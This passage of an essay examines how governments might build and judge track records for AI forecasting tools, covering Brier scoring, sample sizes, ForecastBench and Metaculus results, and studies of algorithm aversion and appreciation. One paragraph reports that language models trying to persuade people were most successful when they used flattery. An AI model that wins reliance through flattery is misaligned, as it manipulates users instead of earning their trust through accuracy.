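Late outcomes make diagnosis harder because they leave more possible causes. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval game in which 26 players divided their aircraft between attack and defence once a minute, with a separate AI adviser for each, and saw their final score after up to seven minutes. The timing of the defence mattered most, but after a bad game players often delayed their attacks and kept the same poor defence. The sample is small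 and the advisers weren't language models. Still, if people misread the cause of a defeat after a seven-minute game, officials will often misread the cause of a policy failure that takes two years to appear.

### When the model changes

An update that makes a tool more accurate can still lead its users to make more errors, because they have learned where the old version fails. Suppose an office asks a forecaster 100 questions a month. The forecaster gets the 20 questions about new technology wrong and the other 80 right. Staff have learned this, so they research the 20 themselves and accept the rest, and the office makes no errors. The supplier then releases a version that is right on all the technology questions but wrong on ten of the others, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. Staff still research only the technology questions, so the office now makes ten errors a month.

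Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measured this problem by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 70 out of 80 in the example. They confirmed that a more accurate update can hurt a team's performance, and found that ordinary training methods didn't produce compatible updates on three realistic tasks. They propose penalising new errors during training, which makes the new version somewhat less accurate overall. A supplier could use this method, but a ministry is a small customer and has little power to insist on it.

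Failures can also become harder to summarise as models improve. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) looked at 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill they require. It counted a skill as a weakness worth teaching if a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The later model GPT-4o had only one, so teaching it to users would have warned them about just 11% of that model's errors.

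That comparison covers only two models, both now old, on one kind of problem. But the general pattern seems plausible, because developers are likely to fix common and obvious weaknesses first.

If a model lasts four months, an office needs to use it about 150 times a month to be likely to see a failure that occurs once in 200 uses. The office could keep an old version that it understands until the supplier withdraws it, but would get worse answers. A better idea is to save every question on which a past model failed and put them all to each new one. This takes an afternoon and shows which old warnings still apply, but it won't find new weaknesses.

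### How organisations remember and forget

An analyst who understands a forecaster's flaws can leave, so the organisation needs to hold the knowledge too. Research on factories offers a way to think about how organisations learn. Workers usually need less time per unit as they make more. The standard learning curve is y = a × x^(−b), where y is the hours needed for the latest unit, x is the total number made so far, a is the hours needed for the first, and b sets how quickly the hours fall. With b = 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the hours by 20%.

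The curve assumes that nobody forgets. Linda Argote, an American researcher on organisational learning, tested this with Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), using records from shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War. They replaced total output with a stock of knowledge that fades:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

Here q is the month's output and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. Their results suggested rapid forgetting. If λ is 0.75, only 3% of the original knowledge remains after a year without production. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson used better data on the same ships and found much slower forgetting.

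The difference matters for a small team. At a constant rate of use, the stock levels off at q/(1 − λ). A team that uses a forecaster ten times a year would never hold the experience of more than about three uses if λ is 0.75, or about 17 if λ is 0.95, both far below 600. The team that asks 5,000 questions a year would hold at least 1,600. Shipbuilding is a distant comparison, and a ministry may forget less because it can write its lessons down. But if an office rarely uses a tool, an early start gives it much less experience than the number of years suggests.

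Written rules also depend on people continuing to follow them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed the truth of news with an AI over four weeks. They asked probing questions at first but increasingly just agreed with it. About 27% believed they were getting better at spotting false stories while their unaided performance was getting worse. If an office loses the skill to make its own forecasts, it has one fewer way to notice the tool's mistakes.

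Lessons don't spread between organisations by themselves either. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied 36 pizza shops and found that what one shop learned helped other shops with the same owner but not those with different owners. Ministries could use what AI companies and hedge funds learn about forecasters, but only if someone passes it on to them.

### Incident reporting in aviation

Civil aviation has a system for passing on such lessons. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

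The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go straight to the regulator, and its staff remove names from the reports before adding them to a public database. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. Analysts look for recurring problems and warn the people who can fix them.

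A similar system for AI forecasters could pool experience that no single team can gather. Sixty teams that each make ten major decisions a year would reach 600 uses in one year, provided they used the same model, while a single team would need 60 years. Reports would need to record the question, the model version, the error and how someone caught it. Confidentiality would matter as much as it does for pilots, since middle managers at the intelligence agencies are suspected of resisting the prediction market because it kept a permanent record of their mistakes.

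Aviation is better suited to incident reporting than forecasting is. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it within minutes, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. A reporting system for forecasters would mainly collect mistakes that people can see quickly, such as invented quotations and misread documents. It also couldn't show how common a failure is, because people report only the problems they notice, so a hundred reports could come from a bad tool or from attentive users.

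### Whether testing can replace experience

Much of this learning could happen before an office buys the tool. Evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions, and red teams, groups that try to make a system fail, can concentrate on rare and dangerous cases. If evaluators know the right answers, they need only 600 test questions to find a failure that a small team would take 60 years to encounter.

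Stringham and colleagues examined whether users benefit from learning about failures that someone else has found. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. They then studied a description of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

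The lessons raised people's accuracy at predicting failures from 13% to 87% on general factual questions but lowered it from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied warnings to questions that they didn't fit. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, the same kind of teaching didn't lead people to give more correct answers when using the model; people can know that a tool is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer.

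Published tests are therefore a good substitute for the early part of local experience, when an office would otherwise discover well-known flaws one by one, but they are a poor guide to how the tool handles the office's own files and questions. The program for diagnosing abdominal pain that beat senior doctors in Leeds, for example, did worse than ordinary doctors in Scotland. Outsiders also cannot test how accurate a tool is on long-range policy forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

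Tests of the model also leave out the people using it. Airports address a similar gap by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, then telling them immediately whether they missed one. An office could plant wrong forecasts or false quotations among a tool's real answers, as long as staff knew about the practice and someone removed the planted errors before they reached a minister. This would give staff as many errors as they need to practise on, with immediate feedback. If they caught only three of 20, the office would learn within a week that its human review was a weak safeguard.

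## How long a scored track record takes to build

An office needs a scored track record to know how accurate the tool's real forecasts are, because planted errors test only the office's staff. Telling skill from luck takes hundreds of predictions, and nobody can grade them until the outcomes are known. By then the supplier may have replaced the model that made them.

### Grading a probability

Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, a minister a 30% chance of resigning and a rail strike a 10% chance of happening. The bill passes, the minister resigns and there is no strike. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

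The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when r equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the score were the absolute difference instead of its square, the honest answer would average 0.42 and claiming certainty would average 0.30, so forecasters could improve their expected scores by exaggerating.

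The other term, p(1 − p), comes from the difficulty of the question. For example, nobody can average better than 0.25 on coin tosses. An office can therefore learn little from a score of 0.10 until it knows what others scored on the same questions.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an office wants to know which of two forecasters is better, and gives both the same questions. The number of questions it needs is:

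n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

d is the true difference between their average Brier scores, and s is the standard deviation of their score differences on individual questions. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, n is 21², or about 440.

A difference of 0.02 is realistic to look for. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to a Metaculus research review (2026). The institute estimated then that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, 440 questions are about enough to distinguish a forecaster from one fifteen months behind it.

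The number of questions needed is very sensitive to the inputs. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes four times as many, about 1,760. Comparing two forecasters who usually agree takes far fewer, because s is smaller. If an office compares a new version of a tool with the old one and s is only 0.05, it needs about 50 questions to detect a difference of 0.02.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. Ten questions about one election mostly test whether the forecaster understood that election. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the office has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the office needs about 1,630 questions instead of 440. Metaculus gives some related questions in its bot tournaments a lower weight for this reason.

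### Waiting for the answers

At the $8 Alexander paid per forecast, 440 forecasts would cost about $3,500, and a program could make them all in an afternoon. If the forecasts are about events a year away, the office still has to wait a year to score them, however much computing power it has.

Questions can take longer to resolve than planned. In July 2024, superforecasters answered 90 questions from prediction sites for ForecastBench. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that only 57 of those questions had resolved two years later.

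An office can also mislead itself by grading its long-range forecasts too soon. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030. After a year, ten of them have happened, and none of the other 90 questions can resolve as "no" before 2030. The ten graded forecasts each score 0.49, which is very poor, even though the forecaster may turn out perfectly calibrated. The office should wait until the deadline to grade the whole set, or ask about shorter periods.

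The model also changes during this time. If a supplier replaces its model every four months, an office can't grade any version's one-year forecasts until at least eight months after that version is replaced. Keeping an old version doesn't solve the problem, because its knowledge goes out of date. The Metaculus review cites a test on past events in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as models' training data aged. Letting the models look up news reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

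Even a record under a single name may combine the results of several models. Outside developers can switch their bots to a newer model during a Metaculus season, while Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed. Switching is sensible in a contest, but an office reading the final ranking can't tell how much each model contributed.

### AI forecasters and the best people in 2026

ForecastBench is the main large-scale comparison of AI with superforecasters. Its questions have no known answers when the models make their forecasts, so, as Epoch AI points out, the models can't have learned the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction sites and more often concern one-off events. A new system joins the main ranking after 50 days, although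 early results on dataset questions usually appear after about ten.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters were better, but they don't establish parity either, because a test with limited data can easily miss a modest difference.

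The human data in the comparison is limited to 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust both sides' scores for question difficulty. The humans' 57 resolved market questions count as much toward their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. The institute warned about the age of the human baseline and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

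Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving a team of its best forecasters, the Pros, the same new questions as the bots each season. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so a score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. The table combines the scores Metaculus and Wilson reported.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Significantly behind? |
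|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Winter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A government that assessed AI forecasters in mid-2025 would have had four seasons of careful results showing that the bots were clearly worse than the Pros and not improving. Less than a year later, the gap had almost closed. The results were accurate for the bots of the time but poorly predicted the performance of the ones the government could have bought next.

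The remaining gap is so small that it would take years to measure reliably. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, and its margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the Pros really were 1.25 points better, it would take about 1,650 questions to show it reliably. At around 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take five and a half years.

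The Metaculus Cup that an AI won in September 2026 was an even smaller test. The Cup is open to people and bots and has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. With s at 0.15, the smallest Brier difference that fifty questions can detect is about 0.06, three times the gap between the best model and superforecasters in 2025. A single win could therefore be luck. Bots held five of the top ten places in August, which is harder to attribute to luck, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, still compared such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots, and so had no obvious reason to understate the results.

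### What the market questions measure

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price with each market question. The price comes from the prediction site ten days before the forecast is due and is itself a decent forecast, so Dominus asked how well a program would do if it simply copied the price. Copying would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. Some of the institute's own test models, which couldn't search the news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They had almost no skill of their own, and even with the price they would have scored higher by copying it.

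Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is hard on forecasters because it uses the market price on the day the forecast was due, and most forecasters may have seen only an older, less accurate price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when Dominus tested each alone.

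Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a separate test because others had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi because it was at the top of the same ranking, so luck may have helped to select it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who had similarly said that, with enough attempts, an AI entry will eventually pass the mark by chance.

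None of this shows that AI was worse than the superforecasters, who saw the prices too. Access to prices matters because a ministry's questions rarely have a market price, and a forecaster that mostly adjusts prices will be of little use on them. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI tied with the market in forecasting US interest rate decisions and reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. The test began with the November 2024 decision, and there are only eight decisions a year, so it is weak evidence of which was more accurate.

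### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

Their prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched the Pros but not outperformed them. But it looks less secure than it did in 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind. The Metaculus comparison is the closest to a fair test, since the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them. However, its questions covered a wide range of topics, from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures. In spring 2026 the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions,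 the usual forms for questions about elections. These samples were small.

Nobody seems to have published a large live test, limited to geopolitics, comparing current AI systems with a team of trained forecasters who can use AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, such a test would find little difference in accuracy however long it ran. That would be fairly good news for a government, because an AI system as accurate as such a team, at a few dollars a question, is useful even if it never improves.

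### Ways to shorten the wait

An office can ask many questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a contest called MiniBench that runs every two weeks, alongside the four-month main tournament. With enough short questions, an office could grade 440 forecasts within a month or two.

But questions that resolve quickly are often easy. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so there is little to predict. Rankings on market questions also remain unstable after the 50-day wait. Dominus notes that, by the institute's own analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter at that point stay there.

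Another way is to test the model on past events. An office could grade thousands of one-year forecasts today, because the outcomes are already known. But the answer may leak to the model, either through its training data or through a web search that returns a page updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. The Metaculus review cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had never seen it.

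A few leaked answers can noticeably improve a system's score on past questions. On past ForecastBench questions, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Leaked answers to 3% of the questions could be enough to explain that lead. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and the share of affected questions could be higher, because each forecast draws on many results. They also ran a live test against market prices, but it had only 64 questions, which they acknowledged was too few.

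Even if no answer leaks, a new model may look better than an old one only because it was trained closer to the date of the questions. FutureSearch, which tests models on saved copies of the web, warns that such a model knows the recent news better and so searches more effectively. Tests on past events are still good for finding bugs and choosing between designs, and some systems developed this way later did well in live contests. I would trust these tests less as proof that a forecaster has matched the best humans.

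Developers could avoid most leakage by training a model only on old data. If a model had read nothing written after 2015, it could forecast the following ten years and evaluators could grade it the same day. This is the only shortcut that gives immediate evidence about ten-year forecasts. However, training a separate model is expensive, and a single misdated document can give away an answer. The model would probably also be weaker than current ones, because less text was available in 2015. Evaluators could ask it thousands of questions, but all of them would cover the same decade, so the track record would include only one pandemic.

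Finally, the record can belong to a method or an organisation instead of a single model. Cassi has kept roughly the same design while improving the parts, and a customer might reasonably trust the company's way of testing new versions. But such a record grows with the number of versions, not the number of forecasts. If each version a supplier released had a 28% chance of being bad, nine in a row would still be good 5% of the time. Even ten thousand graded forecasts from those nine versions would not narrow the range of plausible failure rates for new versions.

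When its supplier updates the tool, an office can combine these methods by running both versions on the same live questions for a few weeks. Because the two versions will usually agree, about 50 answers might be enough to catch a serious decline. The old record then remains useful as the standard the new version has to match. This is far quicker than building a new record, but it covers only the kinds of question that resolve within those few weeks.

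### From short questions to harder ones

In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI had matched or beaten the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers now had to learn how far this success extends. Decisions in the critical period will mostly depend on other kinds of question. Alexander's list of open problems includes conditional questions, causal questions and questions about AI progress.

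Conditional questions are slow to grade. A forecast of whether unemployment will rise if a government passes a certain law can't be graded unless the law passes. If conditions come true one time in five, an office has to ask 2,200 questions to get 440 graded forecasts. AI was weak on these questions earlier, apparently because it didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, and the Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test.

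Causal questions are harder still. As Alexander explains, a forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy in 2026 would both help them win and persist into 2027. The forecast would score well, but voters couldn't use it to judge which party is better for the economy. A government choosing a policy needs to know what effect the policy will have, and a forecaster who scores well on conditional questions may not be able to predict that effect.

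AI can tackle the problem by brute force, making a forecast for every combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country is at war, give 1,024 combinations. The institute is testing such methods in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see both outcomes, which is impossible with real history. A game is much simpler than a country, but researchers could use it to measure how much accuracy AI loses in going from plain to conditional to causal questions.

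A different problem with long-range questions is that small errors multiply. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following the one before. The probability of the whole chain is 11%. A forecaster that puts each step at 90% will estimate 35%, more than three times too high. Yet on the single steps, this mistake adds only 0.01 to its Brier score, and an office would need about 1,760 questions to notice a difference that small between two forecasters. The office would find the flaw much sooner by checking calibration, because only about 80 of every hundred events that the forecaster put at 90% would have happened.

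Some people have begun to record longer-range forecasts so they can be graded later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities that experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems gave to political events, and readers can sort them by how far off the events are. Recording such forecasts now takes little effort, and it is the only part of a long-range record that nobody can add later.

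Evidence from human forecasters suggests that skill at predicting other subjects doesn't carry over well to AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

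The reverse also seems to be true. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical predictions in researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* had held up, while most of the political ones hadn't. This is one forecaster, and AI systems' skill may be more even across subjects than a person's because they read so widely. But so far, AI forecasters have made the same mistake as the superforecasters. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one, so the forecast scores 0.90.

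Results on short-range questions are therefore more useful for rejecting forecasters than for approving them. A tool that can't predict next month's inflation shouldn't be trusted about 2035, but predicting it well shows only that the tool researches well and handles probabilities sensibly. A government should want a separate record of the tool's forecasts about AI before relying on it for decisions about AI.

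Part of that record could grow quickly, because new models, test results and company announcements appear every week. An office could collect 440 graded forecasts about them within months. But most of these forecasts would depend on how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster that misjudged the trend would get many of them wrong together. They might amount to only a few independent tests, and it could take years of unexpected turns in AI progress to learn whether a forecaster can predict them.

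## Whether a good record makes leaders and the public rely on a tool

People may not know that a tool is accurate, and even if they do, they may still ignore its advice. The US intelligence agencies' prediction market seems to have had both problems.

People also act on advice without ever checking how accurate it is. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, mostly for information or practical guidance. Few of them are likely to have looked up its test scores first. Psychologists have studied how much a tool's record of accuracy affects people's reliance on it, mostly using simple statistical models as the tools, and their results seem at first to conflict.

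### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's errors. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted the class percentile that real business students had reached. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true answer after each. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

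People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them, across the five experiments, had seen it beat the human. Seeing a human's errors, which were usually larger, didn't make people significantly less likely to choose the human. This tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative, is called algorithm aversion. It also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

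The aversion may also come partly from how often people saw the model miss, even though it was better than they were. Its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. At that rate, someone who watched 15 of the model's predictions saw about 12 that were too far off to earn anything. However, the aversion also appeared when the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In one of the two experiments with that task, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance among people who had seen the model do better.

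This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust with a scored track record, because the record shows every miss. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 30 of them won't happen. An official who sees those 30 misses one by one may rely on the forecaster too little.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people's trust in a system grew with experience if it was right at least 70% of the time, and shrank if it was right less often. People may therefore care more about how often a tool is right than about whether it beats the alternative. If so, forecasters will have the most trouble winning trust on hard questions, where even the best possible forecast often looks wrong.

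### A little control over the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more likely to use an imperfect model if they could change its answers slightly. Participants knew the model's average error before they chose between its forecasts and their own. The table shows how many chose the model.

| Task | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast allowed |
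|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) |
| States' airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) |
| Students' test scores, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

The size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. People who could move a forecast by at most 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average. They still made better forecasts than the group that couldn't change anything, because more of them used the model. In a further experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were afterwards more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again.

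A ministry could copy this by letting officials adjust an AI forecast by a few percentage points and recording both the original and the adjusted figures. The adjustments would usually do little harm, but they could do serious harm in forecasts of rare disasters. Moving a forecast from 50% to 52% hardly matters, while moving one from 3% to 1% cuts the estimated risk by two thirds and could persuade a minister to skip a precaution that is worth taking at 2%.

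Giving people control over the model did not change its accuracy, so this remedy would presumably win users for a bad model too. A supplier could add a slider to a poor forecaster and sell more copies, which would increase reliance on it without improving its calibration.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite reaction. They measured how far people moved toward a piece of advice:

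weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was credited to an algorithm, and 30% when it was credited to other people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore have moved to 174 for an algorithm and 177 for people. People favored the algorithm's advice even when predicting whether two strangers would find each other attractive. The team asked 119 researchers to predict that result, and on average they expected people to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

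The two sets of findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and in the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results also preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the alternative is. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people chose a model's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

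Experts were less willing than the public to take advice in an experiment by Logg and colleagues, which gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The public gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people, while the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it covers only three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. But the experiment is one of the few on the kind of people who would have to use an AI forecaster in government.

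People can like algorithms and still rely on them too little. In a final experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 people, which should have made it far better than any single guess. They gave it only about a third of the weight.

Two recent meta-analyses suggest that neither reaction is the rule. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would still be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

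*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which drew on more than 160 studies, found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task didn't call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example that meets both conditions and skin cancer diagnosis as one that fails the second. It adds that a recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal while the applicants strongly disagree. Similarly, a finance ministry could be happy to use a forecast of what a benefit cut would save, while the claimants are outraged by its use. Asking people whether they trust AI in general is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept a particular forecast.

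### Advice from language models

People trust language models a good deal from the start. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advice from a model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for advice from another participant. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the human. But trust in the models mostly didn't grow, and it fell when people saw evidence that the model was wrong.

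This looks like algorithm appreciation followed by a milder form of aversion. The comparison isn't exact, because the consistently helpful model in these experiments made no mistakes during the practice rounds, which no forecaster can match. The models could also try to persuade people, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which suggests that some of the reliance had little to do with accuracy.

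Advice can influence people only if they look at it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts for an imaginary city, receive advice and then revise their forecasts. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. When they had to take an extra step to get one AI's advice, some never tried.

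A tool's average influence is roughly the chance that someone consults it times the weight they give it. If a minister checks an AI forecast before one decision in five and gives it half the weight, the forecast supplies about a tenth of the minister's judgement overall. Printing the forecast on the first page of every briefing could raise that share to a half, even if the minister trusted it no more than before. For a busy office, this may be easier than improving the forecast's record.

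Some leaders may have a good reason to want more than an AI's forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from the process, because it makes experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together. An AI forecast that arrives in five minutes skips that process. Officials could make their own forecasts before looking at the AI's, though they might then cling to their first guess.

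### Trusting a tool through someone else

Most leaders and citizens will never read a table of Brier scores. If they trust a forecaster, it will be because a person or organisation they already trust vouches for it.

Alexander illustrates this with Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. People pay attention if a campaign says it hired Silver to study a question, but a campaign that hired superforecasters first has to explain what they are. Alexander thinks a well-known AI forecaster could earn a reputation like Silver's, with the advantage that everyone could consult it. People might also accept a figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, because they expect machines to think that way. Both ideas are plausible guesses, and Logg's results slightly support the second.

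The most common proxy will probably be a leader's own adviser, who may have reasons to distort the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri use a mathematical model to show why. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of a strike is 20%, but knows that the minister will also get a forecast of 30% from a chatbot and average the two. The adviser can get the minister to 20% by reporting 10%. In the forecasting experiment, a rule for adjusting advice in this way reduced the average error of people's final answers. In a real ministry, it would also ruin the adviser's scored record by adding forecasts the adviser never believed.

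Outside evaluators could assess tools on behalf of many more people. Forethought's *Design Sketches* essay on collective epistemics proposes public tests of whether AI systems are biased, flattering or overconfident. One is a flip test, which swaps the company or party in an otherwise identical question and checks whether the answer changes. According to the essay, most people won't look at the results whatever anyone does, so the results are meant for journalists and others with an audience.

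But many people distrust any single evaluator, especially on politics. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden therefore wants as many groups as possible to have a technically competent body they trust to check an AI's methods. Organisations with different political affiliations could all inspect one central system. Or each could train its own truth-seeking AI, and they could see whether the answers tend to converge.

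An endorsement from a likely opponent is stronger evidence than one from a friend. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people think a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A friendly evaluator would approve 95% of sound forecasters and 60% of unsound ones, so its approval raises the probability that this one is sound from 50% to only 61%. A hostile evaluator would approve 60% of sound forecasters and 5% of unsound ones, so its approval raises the probability to 92%. An evaluator so hostile that it never approves anything provides no evidence, because its verdict is the same for every forecaster.

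That last case is the main weakness of Finnveden's proposal. A party that expects accurate forecasts to hurt it has little reason to take part honestly. Forethought's essay raises a similar concern about software that rates public figures, since the least reliable figures would gain the most from discrediting it or launching a rival. Also, if the parties' own AIs had all learned from much the same text, they could share the same mistakes, so their convergence would be weaker evidence than it looks.

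Alexander suggests using prediction markets to settle such disputes. If one side's AI predicts that a president will do well and the other side's predicts the opposite, people can see which AI wins money from the other. They don't have to trust an evaluator, but they do need a question that both sides accept, and they have to wait for the answer.

### Agreement across political divides

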